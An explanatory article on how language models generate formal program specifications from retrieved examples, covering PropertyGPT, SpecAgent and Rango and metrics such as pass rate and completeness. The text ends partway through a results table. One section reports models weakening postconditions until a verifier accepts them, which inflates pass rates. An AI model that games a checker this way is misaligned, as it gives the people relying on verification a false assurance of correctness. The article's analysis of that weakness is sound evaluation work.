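# Generating Program Specifications from Retrieved Examples: How the Size and Quality of the Knowledge Base Affect the Result

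## What is being generated, and how is its quality judged?

A program specification states what a piece of code must do, in a formal language that a tool can check. Engineers use specifications for formal verification, in which a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Verification is worth the effort where faults are expensive, as in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The bottleneck is writing the specifications, which people mostly do by hand. This is slow and requires training that few programmers have.

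Large language models can draft specifications from code. A common way to help them is to keep a knowledge base of code that already has specifications, retrieve the entries most like the new code, and put them in the model's prompt. The model's output then depends partly on what the knowledge base contains and which entries are retrieved.

### The parts of a specification

Almost every digital token has a function named `transfer`. Vogelsteller and Buterin (2015), in *ERC-20*, the standard interface for tokens on the Ethereum blockchain, define it as moving a given amount from the caller's account to a recipient. The function should abort if the caller has too little, and a transfer of zero tokens counts as a normal transfer. Stripped to its core, the code has two working lines:

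```
function transfer(recipient, amount) {
    balance[caller]    -= amount;
    balance[recipient] += amount;
}
```

When a call aborts, or "reverts", the blockchain undoes everything the call did. In recent versions of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, a call reverts automatically if a subtraction would go below zero, so the first line also stops anyone from spending tokens they don't have.

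A *precondition* is what must hold before the function runs, for instance that the caller owns at least `amount` tokens. A *postcondition* is what must hold afterwards, for instance that the recipient's balance has grown. Logicians write the pair around the function as $\{p\}\,f\,\{q\}$. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *PropertyGPT*, a system that generates specifications for smart contracts, reduce the verifier's task to an implication, which in simplified form is

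$$sp(f, p) \Rightarrow q$$

Here $sp(f,p)$, the "strongest postcondition", describes exactly the states that $f$ can reach from a state satisfying $p$. The proof succeeds if $q$ is true in all of them.

To verify a method with a loop, a verifier also needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true each time the loop is about to start another pass. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) includes a Java method that starts from a number `num` and adds 2 to it `t` times. The postcondition is that the result equals `num + 2t`. The verifier cannot run the loop for every possible `t`, so it uses the invariant that, at pass `i`, the running total equals `num + 2(i − 1)`. It proves that the invariant holds at the start and that a single pass preserves it. The invariant therefore still holds when the loop ends, where `i` equals `t + 1`, and substituting this value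 gives the postcondition. Without the invariant, the verifier cannot prove the postcondition, even though it is true.

A *contract invariant* is a statement about a smart contract's stored data that holds before and after every function call. For example, a token's balances must add up to its total supply. A *cross-function rule* constrains how several functions work together. The ERC-20 function `approve` lets an owner authorise another account to spend a set sum through `transferFrom`, and a cross-function rule could require that an account approved for ten tokens never moves more than ten. In work on smart contracts, each of these statements is usually called a "property".

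The Prover, a verifier from Certora, handles such statements in a typical way. According to Certora, the tool considers every combination of values for the variables that a rule leaves open. Lines marked `require` discard some combinations, and lines marked `assert` must be true in all the rest. If a combination breaks an assertion, the tool prints it as a counterexample, and if none does, the rule passes. A verifier may also run out of time on hard problems without reaching an answer.

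A proof can fail even when the statement is true. An example in Certora's course material is the statement that no account holds more than the total supply, which is true of any sound token. The first attempt to prove it fails on `transfer` because the tool assumes the bound only for the account it is checking. The tool therefore allows a starting state in which another account holds far too much and transfers it to the account being checked. The person writing the specification has to strengthen the invariant before the proof works.

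### Few examples to learn from

Specifications are rare in public code, so models see few of them in training. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports about 779 GitHub results for Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, compared with more than 5 million repositories for popular languages such as Java and Python. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a crawl of the internet for Dafny code left about 1,200 usable samples after cleaning. Although C is widely used, *CASP* (2025) reports the same scarcity of C code annotated in ACSL, its standard specification language, and suggests that this is because much of the annotated code is not openly licensed. *Formal Disco* (2026) cites a shortage of programs as well as specifications in the verification-ready dialect of Rust.

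Example specifications are somewhat easier to find for smart contracts, because auditors write properties for paying clients and publish some of them. But when Liu and colleagues went through 61 Certora audit reports from 2019 to 2023, they dropped 38 projects whose code or properties were unavailable, which left 623 properties from 23 projects. Documentation also has gaps. Wang and Sun (2026), who present *KBSPEC*, a system for the Java specification language JML, found official tutorial pages that were still empty placeholders.

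When Le-Cong and colleagues asked open-weight models of the time to write JML specifications with no example in the prompt, up to 77% of a model's responses were invalid, and some were plain English descriptions of the method. A model that responds this way may be able to interpret the code but not write the notation.

### In-context learning, embeddings and retrieval

In in-context learning, the prompt contains a solved example, and the language model applies the pattern to new code. The model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, don't change. From a verified specification of another token's `transfer`, a model can learn the syntax for comparing a balance before and after a call, and perhaps also the idea of checking both accounts. Liu and colleagues preferred this to fine-tuning, which is further training on specifications, partly because new examples can be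 added to the collection without retraining.

To find a suitable example, the system needs a measure of likeness between pieces of code. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

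which equals 1 when the directions coincide and falls as they diverge. Two token functions that move a balance from one account to another should score high even if their variable names differ.

To retrieve examples, the system embeds the new code, compares the result with a stored vector for each entry, and takes the closest entries. The part of an entry used in this comparison is its retrieval key. In PropertyGPT, the key is only the entry's code, because the new code has no specification to compare. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for C programs, matches functions by structural features such as loops and pointers instead of embeddings.

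Knowledge-base size, $N$, is the number of entries in the collection, while $k$ is the number of examples shown in one prompt. $N$ can be hundreds of times larger than $k$. PropertyGPT has $N = 623$ and shows one property at a time. SpecAgent has 184 annotated functions and shows at most three. Wang and Sun start from 83 entries, set a size limit of 300 and show three. A larger $k$ makes the prompt longer, while a larger $N$ does not but can change which entries rank highest. If entries are only added and the embedding stays the same, the best match cannot become less similar to the query, but it can become less useful, since similar code may have a poor specification.

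### One function, four specifications

Suppose a model has to specify `transfer`, and consider four things it might write.

The first specification requires that `amount` be greater than 2 and less than 1, and asserts something about the balances. No amount meets both conditions, so the assertion can never fail and the specification is *vacuous*. Certora's *Vacuity* warns that the Prover marks such rules as verified unless the user switches on an extra check. Real cases are harder to spot. For example, a rule in Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* makes a deposit and then a transfer with the same call details. In that contract, `deposit` reverts unless the caller attaches money and `transfer` reverts if the caller does, so no run reaches the assertion.

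A *weak* specification might require only that a transfer between two different accounts does not lower the recipient's balance. This is true and it verifies, but a `transfer` function that did nothing would also satisfy it.

The third rule requires the caller's balance to fall by `amount` and the recipient's to rise by `amount`. It is wrong because the caller and the recipient can be the same account, whose balance then stays the same. The Prover returns this case as a counterexample. The rule reads like a faithful translation of the standard, and Certora's *ERC20 Example* begins with it.

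The *strong* specification fixes this by treating two cases separately. A transfer between different accounts changes each balance by `amount`, while a transfer from an account to itself leaves the balance unchanged.

Breaking the code in five ways and rerunning the verifier shows which of the four would catch a bug. Deleting the first line lets the caller send tokens without losing any, and deleting the second takes tokens from the caller without giving them to the recipient. Flipping the sign in the first line gives the caller extra tokens, and flipping it in the second takes tokens from the recipient. The fifth change adds a line that refuses transfers of zero tokens, which violates the ERC-20 standard.

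| Specification | Compiles | Verifies on the correct code | Damaged versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | yes | yes | 0 of 5 |
| Weak | yes | yes | 1 of 5 |
| Strong | yes | yes | 4 of 5 |
| Wrong | yes | no | does not count |

The weak rule flags only the version that takes tokens from the recipient. The wrong rule flags all five buggy versions, but it also flags the correct code, so its result cannot distinguish them. Even the strong rule misses the ban on zero transfers, because the Prover ignores calls that revert by default. Catching that bug takes a separate rule. The strong rule also does not restrict what happens to third accounts.

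### Compile rate and pass rate

The lowest hurdle is syntax:

$$\text{compile rate} = \frac{\text{specifications that compile}}{\text{specifications generated}}$$

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's first attempt compiled for 234 of 370 properties (63%). Feeding compiler errors back to the model raised the rate to 87%, and most of the remaining failures involved undeclared variables. The compilation rate can help diagnose a model that does not know the notation, but it cannot distinguish between the four specifications above, because they all compile.

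Most papers lead with the next hurdle:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{programs whose specification the verifier accepts}}{\text{all programs}}$$

Wang and Sun also report a fail rate, the share of programs on which the verifier finds at least one error. The two rates add up to less than 100% because the verifier sometimes times out or crashes. Some earlier studies counted such cases as failures. Le-Cong and colleagues count them separately because, they argue, an undecided specification often just lacks detail.

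A pass means that the specification agrees with the code, even if the code doesn't do what the programmer wanted. If the first line of `transfer` is missing, a model reading that code may write that a transfer to a different account leaves the caller's balance the same, and the verifier will accept it. Pass rate therefore measures quality only when the code is right. For this reason, Le-Cong and colleagues started with 966 machine-written Java programs, kept the 824 that passed their tests, and checked these by hand, which left 700. When the goal is to find bugs, a sensible property is valuable if it fails on suspect code, and a person has to decide whether the property or the code is at fault.

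Automatic checks catch the clearest cases of rules that pass without testing anything. Certora's tool can test whether any run reaches the end of a rule, and whether an assertion would be true regardless of the code. Certora's *Checking Specifications* gives an example of such an assertion in the rule `something_is_always_transferred`, which in effect compares the recipient's final balance with itself. It also warns that a vacuity check is a poor measure of coverage. The weak `transfer` rule would pass both checks.

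### Precision and recall against human-written specifications

Another way to judge the output is to compare it with what experts wrote for the same code. Liu and colleagues use

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{human properties that the output reproduces}}{\text{all human properties}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{generated properties that match a human one}}{\text{all generated properties}}$$

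Suppose an expert wrote two properties for the token, the strong transfer rule and the invariant about total supply. A model produces four: the strong rule in two different wordings, the weak rule, and a rule that zero transfers must go through. Recall is one out of two. Precision is two out of four, although all four properties are true and the last one is worth having. This also happens in practice. For one project in their test, Liu and colleagues counted 16 generated properties as false positives, but later found that 11 of them held for the contract and the experts had not written them down.

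"Precision" has a second meaning in this field. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, another system for C programs, count a generated statement as correct if the verifier accepts it alongside the human-written ones, even if it matches none of them. The four token properties would score 100% by that definition. Comparing PropertyGPT's 64% precision with SpecSyn's 97% therefore does not show which system is better.

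Recall depends on deciding when two specifications are equivalent, and comparing their text will not do. For two different accounts, "the recipient gains `amount` and the sum of both balances is unchanged" means the same as the strong rule, in other words. When both versions are in the same language and refer to the same point in the program, a verifier can settle the question. In the SpecSyn study the researchers joined the human statement $\hat{s}$ to the generated statements $s_1,\dots,s_m$ with a two-way implication,

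$$\hat{s} \Leftrightarrow (s_1 \wedge \dots \wedge s_m)$$

and counted $\hat{s}$ as covered if the verifier could prove it. Liu and colleagues had no such tool. Certora's properties are in the company's own language and concern compiled bytecode, while PropertyGPT writes in a different language about source code, and nothing automatic translates between the two. Two of the authors, each with five years of research and auditing experience, compared the properties independently, and a third broke ties. Human judges can see past differences of notation that would stop a tool. They can also be generous, particularly towards their own system, and the published labels are the main safeguard against that.

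### Completeness, and what a higher pass rate can hide

Expert specifications are too scarce for most test programs to have one. The usual substitute is the exercise with the damaged `transfer` functions. Software testers call the damaged versions mutants, and

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{mutants that the verifier rejects}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

where the count leaves out mutants that behave exactly like the original, since no specification could or should reject them. On the five mutants above the strong rule scores 80%, the weak one 20% and the vacuous one 0%.

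*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives an example of a weak specification. A Dafny program returns the elements that two arrays have in common, and its specification requires that every element of the result be in both arrays. If the block that adds elements is deleted, the program always returns an empty list but still verifies. The specification must also require that every shared element be in the result. Amaral and colleagues mutated 794 real Dafny programs, examined by hand 284 of the mutants that still verified, and found five weak specifications that people had written and presumably trusted.

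Le-Cong and colleagues compared the mutant measure with human judgments of completeness. Annotators judged 8 of 20 generated specifications complete and 12 incomplete. The complete ones averaged 0.91 on the measure and the incomplete ones 0.77, and agreement with the annotators was substantial (Cohen's kappa 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample is small, however, and the 0.77 average means that a specification with an obvious gap can still score high. Scores also depend on the mutants and the checking method, so scores from different studies should not be ranked together. *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Wahid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested properties on random inputs instead of proving them, and the human-written properties in that study rejected only about 32% of mutants.

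Completeness makes sense only for a specification that passes, which leaves the question of what to do with the programs that fail. Wang and Sun report two averages. Let $c_i$ be the completeness for program $i$, $P$ the set of programs that pass, and $n$ the number of all programs, with $c_i = 0$ wherever the specification fails:

$$\text{C@Pass} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} c_i, \qquad \text{C@All} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

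It follows that C@All is the pass rate multiplied by C@Pass. Three invented methods on ten programs show how the measures can disagree:

| Method | Passing programs and their completeness | Pass rate | C@Pass | C@All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 at 0.9 | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| B | 4 at 0.9 and 4 at 0.2 | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| C | 9 at 0.3 | 90% | 30% | 27% |

Method C has the highest pass rate but achieves the least, because it writes undemanding specifications everywhere. A method that wrote "true" as the postcondition of every function would have a pass rate of 100% and a C@All of zero. C@Pass misleads in the opposite direction. Method B keeps everything that method A achieved and adds four weak specifications, yet its C@Pass is 55%, compared with 90% for method A. Le-Cong and colleagues report that the model CodeLlama 34B, with no examples in its prompt, had a completeness of 100% but a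 pass rate of 0.1%, or about one program in 700.

Most systems let the model revise its output until the verifier accepts it, which encourages weak specifications because relaxing the postcondition is often the shortest way to a proof. Wang and Sun found that between 33% and 51% of the repairs their system had stored relaxed the postcondition. Examples in the prompt can also raise the pass rate while lowering completeness. In the Le-Cong study, two fixed examples and some notes on syntax raised DeepSeek-V3's pass rate from 8.4% to 15.5%, while completeness among passing programs fell from 89.6% to 85.2%. C@All, the product of the two, still rose from about 7.5% to 13.2%. It is unclear from these averages whether the model wrote weaker specifications for the same programs or began to pass on harder ones. Finding out would require comparing completeness on the programs that pass in both conditions.

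C@All also has a flaw, because it treats two half-complete specifications as equal to one complete one, and whether they are depends on the use. Ma and colleagues show in the *SpecSyn* paper that, for a parser of security certificates, an earlier system generated correct but trivial statements, such as that a loop counter stays between 0 and `n`. These statements passed, but the property the engineers wanted to prove still could not be proved.

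## How does a system get from new code to a prompt with examples?

PropertyGPT uses embeddings to find its examples, and SpecAgent uses structural features. Rango, which writes proofs for existing specifications, finds similar proofs by the names that occur in them.

### PropertyGPT: one prompt for each match

Liu and colleagues prepare the knowledge base in advance, storing each code vector with a link to the property that experts wrote for that code. It includes properties that the audited code violated, which still describe what the code should have done. Automatic clustering sorted the properties into six overlapping groups, including token behaviour, arithmetic and voting.

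Suppose the new code is the `transfer` function of an unfamiliar token. PropertyGPT embeds it with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and takes the dot product of this vector with every stored vector. According to *Question on text-embedding-ada-002*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, all of this model's vectors have length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine similarity. PropertyGPT keeps every entry above a similarity threshold, and Liu and colleagues give 0.8 as an example. That typically leaves 10 to 20 properties, or about 2 to 3% of the collection.

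The 0.8 threshold, which Liu and colleagues call conservative, is less strict than it sounds. In another forum thread, *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user compared a sentence about a recession with one about tulips and got 0.70 from the same embedding model. If unrelated texts score about 0.7, a threshold of 0.8 is only a third of the way from unrelated to identical. Two unrelated Solidity functions may well score higher than two unrelated English sentences because they share keywords and layout.

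A threshold, unlike a fixed number of matches, also lets the number of matches grow with the knowledge base. Doubling the knowledge base with similar material would roughly double the number of matches, and each match requires at least one call to the language model. Code that isn't similar enough to anything in the knowledge base gets no match, and so no example.

PropertyGPT makes a separate prompt for each match and uses it to generate one new property with a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

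The prompt for a cross-function rule contains:

- the function to be specified and the whole contract around it
- the retrieved property
- a sample of the output language's syntax
- instructions to follow the retrieved property's structure without copying its variable or function names.

The prompt includes a syntax sample because PropertyGPT's own language, an extension of Solidity, differs from Certora's. PropertyGPT uses the old code to find the property but leaves that code out of the prompt, so the model gets a specification without the program it describes. If the old rule mentions a variable called `reserve`, the model has only the name to indicate what it stood for.

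The system prompts the model for a property of the same type as the retrieved one, whether that is a rule, a precondition or a postcondition. It therefore cannot generate a type of property that is absent from the knowledge base, however capable the model is.

The prompt for preconditions and postconditions also contradicts itself. One instruction forbids Solidity's ternary operator, a one-line form of "if", and requires "if/else" instead, but three instructions later the prompt forbids "if/else" and requires the ternary operator. This contradiction may cause some of the errors that PropertyGPT has to repair.

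### Repairing the candidates

When a candidate doesn't compile, the model gets the compiler's message, which gives the location and cause of the error, and PropertyGPT allows up to nine attempts to fix it. The share of properties that compile rises from 63% without repair to 74% after one attempt, 84% after five, and 87% after nine, so most of the gain comes from the early attempts.

If a candidate refers to a variable that doesn't exist, the repair prompt instructs the model to express the idea another way or, failing that, to delete the line. Deleting the line removes the error, but it may also remove the part of the property that was worth proving, and the compile rate doesn't capture that loss.

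A candidate can also compile without calling the function it is supposed to test. PropertyGPT checks for this separately. If the call is missing, it sends the model a special prompt that includes the retrieved property again and an instruction to add the call.

PropertyGPT asks the model to revise a property only when it fails to compile or fails this check. It doesn't ask for a revision when the prover rejects a property, because the rejection may have exposed a bug in the contract. This also avoids pushing the model towards weaker postconditions.

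### Ranking the candidates

Fifteen matches may leave a dozen properties that compile, and PropertyGPT ranks them to decide which ones to prove. Let $f$ be the new code and $\phi_1$ the property generated for it, and let $g$ be the old code and $\phi_2$ the retrieved property. The score is a weighted sum of four embedding similarities:

$$\text{Score}(f,\phi_1) = 0.134\,X_{\text{raw}}(f,g) + 0.556\,X_{\text{sum}}(f,g) + 0.141\,Y_{\text{raw}}(\phi_1,\phi_2) + 0.168\,Y_{\text{sum}}(\phi_1,\phi_2)$$

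$X_{\text{raw}}$ compares the two pieces of code directly, and $X_{\text{sum}}$ compares plain-English summaries of them written by a language model. $Y_{\text{raw}}$ and $Y_{\text{sum}}$ do the same for the two properties. Liu and colleagues added the summaries because code that does the same job can look quite different.

Here are two candidates for the new `transfer` function, with invented similarities. One comes from another token's `transfer` and the other from a `burn` function, which destroys tokens.

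| Source of the candidate | $X_{\text{raw}}$ | $X_{\text{sum}}$ | $Y_{\text{raw}}$ | $Y_{\text{sum}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `transfer` | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.932 |
| `burn` | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.882 |

For the `transfer` candidate the sum is

$$0.134(0.92) + 0.556(0.95) + 0.141(0.88) + 0.168(0.93) \approx 0.932$$

It wins by 0.05, and practically all of this comes from the summaries of the code. The other three differences nearly cancel out.

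Two candidates from the same old function have the same code similarity, so their ranking depends only on how closely each new property resembles the one it came from. The score doesn't measure whether a property is true or how much of the program's behaviour it specifies.

Liu and colleagues obtained the weights by linear regression on 3,622 rules that PropertyGPT had generated for code with known human-written rules. The regression target was the similarity between the summary of each generated rule and the summary of the human one. The four similarities together account for about 13% of the variation in that target ($R^2 = 0.13$), and the typical error was 0.029. These figures imply that predicting the average for every rule would have given a typical error of about 0.031, so the formula barely improves on a constant. Similarity between summaries is also a poor target, because the summary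 of a slightly too weak rule may read almost like the summary of the right one.

The results are consistent with this. Liu and colleagues varied how many of the top-ranked properties they kept and compared them with the experts' properties. Precision was 0.64 for the top property alone, 0.65 for the top two, and around 0.60 when they kept more. If the ranking separated good candidates from bad ones, precision would fall much more steeply. Most of the selection seems to happen at retrieval, and the ranking seems mainly to limit how many properties a person has to read.

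Liu and colleagues chose the top two. The prover first tries to show that each property holds from any contract state. If that fails, it searches for a counterexample over short sequences of calls, and a person examines any it finds. For example, PropertyGPT generated a rule for `addEnvelope`, which stores a digital envelope under an identifier. The rule asserted that the identifier had been unused before the call. It failed because the function silently overwrote existing envelopes, and the developers fixed the bug.

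Writing the properties takes most of the time. On 24 contracts that attackers had exploited, writing them took about 12 minutes per project on average, and verification took 34 seconds.

### SpecAgent: matching by structure

SpecAgent, the system for C programs, has a smaller and more uniform collection. Ma and colleagues took all 184 functions from the annotated code in the official ACSL tutorial. A planning step first lists which functions and loops need specifications and what the specifications should cover. The model that writes the annotations can then look up examples.

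The retrieval key is a row of 32 bits that Ma and colleagues call a structural fingerprint. Each bit is 1 if the function has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. Five bits are spare, and the other 27 record:

- parameters, for instance whether there is a pointer, an array or a size
- the kinds of loop, and whether loops are nested
- whether the function reads or writes memory, and whether it allocates or frees any
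- the type of the return value
- branches, and whether they are nested or contain calls
- two constructs of the specification language itself.

Retrieval starts with a filter that drops every stored function whose loop structure or return type is incompatible with the new function's. SpecAgent ranks the rest by Jaccard similarity,

$$J = \frac{\text{number of features that both functions have}}{\text{number of features that at least one of them has}}$$

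and puts up to three of the best into the prompt.

Take a function that finds the largest number in an array:

```
int max(int *a, int n) {
    int m = a[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
    return m;
}
```

Suppose its fingerprint has eight features: a pointer parameter, a size parameter, more than one parameter, a `for` loop, a memory read, an array access, a branch and a numeric return value. A stored function `reset`, which sets every element to zero and returns nothing, fails the filter because of its return type. A stored function `sum`, which adds up the elements, has everything except the branch. The two functions share seven features and have eight between them, so

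$$J(\texttt{max}, \texttt{sum}) = \frac{7}{8} = 0.875$$

A stored function `min`, which differs from `max` only in the direction of the comparison, has the same eight features, so it scores 1 and is the best match. Its specification is a good example to follow, with a loop invariant about the elements seen so far and a postcondition about all of them. But the inequality in the postcondition is wrong for `max`, so the language model has to reverse it.

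The two bits for specification constructs record whether a function's annotations define a reusable predicate or divide its behaviour into named cases. A new function without annotations has neither, so these bits can only enlarge the denominator. If the annotations of `min` defined a predicate, its score would fall from 1 to 8/9, or 0.89. For such functions, the formula therefore slightly favours examples with plainer specifications.

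Unlike PropertyGPT, SpecAgent includes the old code and its specification together, so the prompt shows which line of code each specification statement belongs to. This matters most for loop invariants, because they describe how a particular loop works.

### Rango: a new search at every step

PropertyGPT searches once for each piece of code. Some tasks change as the model works on them, so a match useful at the start may be useless later. KBSPEC, Wang and Sun's system for Java, therefore searches again when it repairs a specification. Its query for the initial specification is the program, and its query for a repair is the current specification and the verifier's error message.

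*Rango* (Thompson, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) takes repeated search furthest, searching for examples before every step of a proof. It writes proofs in Coq, a proof assistant, for theorems that people have already stated, so it provides evidence about retrieval but only indirect evidence about writing specifications. Each step in a Coq proof is a command called a tactic. After each tactic, Coq displays the proof state, which lists the remaining goals and the available assumptions. Rango uses the current proof state as its search query.

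Its knowledge base comes only from the project at hand. It contains the proofs that stand earlier in the same file or in files on which that file depends. Each stored proof passed through many states when its author wrote it, and Rango scores the proof $P$ by the one most similar to the current state $s$:

$$\text{relevance}(P) = \max_{s_i \in \text{states}(P)} \text{similarity}(s, s_i)$$

A long proof can thus rank first because of a single moment in the middle that resembles the present one.

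Rango measures similarity with BM25, a standard text-search formula that involves no neural network. It treats the identifiers in a proof state as words and gives a high score to states that share many of them. Rare identifiers count for more than common ones, because a name that occurs throughout a project is little help in identifying the relevant proof.

An example from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, shows why the repeated search helps. The theorem `memval_inject_compose` is, roughly, that two mappings between values in memory can be chained into one. At the start, Rango retrieves the proof of `val_inject_compose`, a similar theorem in another file about ordinary values. The first steps of that proof work here too, though the whole proof would not work unchanged. Later, when the goal is different, Rango retrieves the proof of `memval_inject_incr`, which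 ends by applying a known lemma. Rango finishes its own proof the same way, by applying `val_inject_compose`.

A separate retriever finds such lemmas with a similar word-counting formula and supplies only their statements, without proofs. The prompt allows up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for retrieved proofs and 512 for lemmas. Rango includes as many whole proofs as fit within the first limit, so the number of examples varies with their length. Thompson and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model on prompts containing retrieved proofs to train it to use such examples, whereas PropertyGPT relies on a general-purpose model.

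They tried other ways of choosing the proofs on all 10,396 theorems of their benchmark:

| How Rango chooses its context | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| BM25 on identifiers | 32.0% |
| TF-IDF, another word-counting formula | 31.7% |
| Embeddings from CodeBERT | 22.0% |
| The lines just before the theorem, with no search | 31.3% |

The gap between BM25 and the CodeBERT embeddings is large, but CodeBERT is a small model from 2020 that nobody had trained to compare proof states. The last row is more surprising, because copying the text above the theorem did almost as well as searching the project, presumably because people tend to put related proofs next to each other. Alternating between the two methods reached 33.5%, so each finds some proofs that the other doesn't. Position in the file is therefore a useful clue alongside similarity, and it requires no computation.

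### What a retrieval key can and cannot pick up

The three keys preserve different things about a program:

| System | What it compares | What it tends to find | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropertyGPT | Embeddings of code | Functions with a similar purpose or vocabulary | A changed operator or a missing check |
| SpecAgent | 27 structural features | Functions with the same kinds of loop, parameter and branch | What the function computes |
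| Rango | Identifiers in proof states | Proofs about the same definitions | Similar proofs that use other names |

Retrieval depends on names more than one might expect from a method meant to capture meaning. *SACL* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed comments and replaced function and variable names with placeholders such as `func_0`, without changing what the code did. The results showed that retrievers had relied heavily on the deleted text. This reliance mostly helps with token contracts, because the ERC-20 standard fixes the names of their main functions. It is riskier for a name like `withdraw`, which can mean taking out one's own deposit in one contract and collecting a share of the fees in another. SpecAgent's fingerprint ignores names, so they neither help nor harm its retrieval.

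Rango relies entirely on names, and this works because it searches only within the project. The same formula, BM25, does badly when the query and the stored text use different words. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) searched for Python functions using English descriptions. BM25 had a correct function among its first ten results for 42% of the queries, compared with 67% for the weakest embedding model and 100% for the best. BM25 therefore suits a knowledge base from the same project, while embeddings are the safer choice when the examples come from elsewhere.

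Embeddings have a different weakness when the specification depends on how the code works inside. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) reports that the models best at finding code with a given function also have the vectors that change least when someone rewrites the implementation. Changes to control flow, such as the form of a loop, had especially little effect. This is useful for postconditions, because two functions that return the largest element of an array need the same postcondition however they search it. But their loop invariants may differ. A loop that runs from the front needs a statement about the elements before position `i`, while a loop that runs from the back needs one about the elements after it. SpecAgent's filter on loop structure suits this better, but even its fingerprint has no bit for the direction of a loop.

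The hardest cases are functions that look almost the same but need different guarantees. Kapoor and Khan tested retrieval on similar cases, using 939 programming tasks, each with a correct solution and up to four copies that contained one small error, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The best of 23 embedding set-ups ranked a correct solution first for only 33% of the queries. This figure rose to 99% when the faulty copies were removed, and was 68% with one faulty copy per task. The embedding therefore almost always found the right task but did little to separate correct solutions from faulty ones. PropertyGPT's queries are code rather than English, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

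Real security fixes are just as hard to detect. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) compared vulnerable C and C++ functions with their patched versions and found an average cosine similarity between 0.98 and 0.999, depending on the embedding model. These values alone don't prove much, since some models give high scores to everything, but the syntax trees offered little more contrast, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.94 over their parts. SpecAgent's fingerprint is coarser than a syntax tree, so adding a safety check to a function that already has several branches may not change any of its bits.

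How much this matters depends on why the two functions differ. Suppose a new token's `transfer` function credits the recipient with slightly less than `amount`:

```
balance[caller]    -= amount;
balance[recipient] += amount - fee;
```

PropertyGPT would probably retrieve the rule for an ordinary transfer, under which the recipient gains the full `amount`. If the missing sum is a mistake, this is the right example, because the model adapts the rule and the prover finds a counterexample that leads to the bug. A retriever sensitive to the difference might instead have found another token with the same flaw.

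But some tokens charge a fee on purpose. For those, the retrieved rule is wrong, and the same counterexample is a false alarm. The model can avoid the false alarm by reading the new code and adapting the rule to subtract the fee, but that change would hide the bug if the fee were a mistake. The two lines of code are the same whether or not the fee is intended, so no retrieval key computed from them can distinguish the cases. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the function, such as documentation or an explanation from someone who knows what the token is for.

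Liu and colleagues met a related difficulty with CVE-2018-17111, a publicly catalogued flaw in a smart contract. The contract had access control, which restricts who may call a function, but used it wrongly. PropertyGPT missed the flaw, although it caught three other access-control faults in the same test. They attribute the miss to the subtle difference between misused and missing access control. They also note that their collection seems to lack properties about access control. A better key might therefore not have helped, because there may have been no suitable example to find.

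## How much do retrieved examples improve the output?

To measure how much examples help, an experimenter has to vary the examples and keep the model, instructions and number of attempts the same. The prompt can contain no examples, the same fixed examples for every program, random examples, or retrieved ones. Comparing fixed examples with none shows how much having examples helps, and comparing retrieved examples with fixed or random ones shows how much retrieval adds. The models in the main comparisons below date from 2022 to 2024 and are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the gains may be different today.

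Liu and colleagues report no run of PropertyGPT without retrieval in the final version of their paper (2025), though they do vary how many top-ranked properties to keep and measure the effect of compiler repair. The row labelled GPT-4 Turbo in their results covers the same 370 properties before repair. The model wrote those with a retrieved property in the prompt, so the row does not show how it performs without retrieval. The recall of 80% therefore reflects the combined effect of the model, the examples and the repairs.

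OpenZeppelin, one of the projects in the PropertyGPT test, comes close to a natural experiment. Other projects import its standard contract code instead of rewriting it, so the knowledge base had few useful examples for it. PropertyGPT reproduced only one of the ten expert properties there, compared with an average of eight out of ten. But with so few relevant examples, it wrote only two properties, both of which matched the experts' work. It is still unknown what GPT-4 Turbo would have written without an example. A simple test would give the model the same contracts and syntax sample, leave out the retrieved property, and have the same judges compare the results.

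### Examples against no examples

The nearest substitute comes from Dafny. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, gave 178 short programming problems in English to two models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. The model had to write the whole method, including its specification, from one of three prompts:

- the description alone
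- the description, the method's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) and three test cases
- the description and five retrieved examples, each of which works through a similar problem step by step, from the signature to the postconditions and then the code.

Two of the researchers spent about 220 hours building the 50-entry knowledge base, or more than four hours per entry, even though they started from existing Python solutions. Retrieval took two rounds. The system first retrieved three stored problems with similar descriptions, which the model used as a guide to draft a signature and postconditions. The system then looked for the five stored methods closest to that draft. The draft lets the system compare specifications, whereas PropertyGPT can compare only code.

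Each problem had up to five attempts. Two of the researchers then read the methods that passed verification and rated the postconditions strong if they described exactly the right outputs.

| Prompt | GPT-4: verified | GPT-4: verified and strong | PaLM-2: verified | PaLM-2: verified and strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 104 (58%) | 34 (19%) | 0 | 0 |
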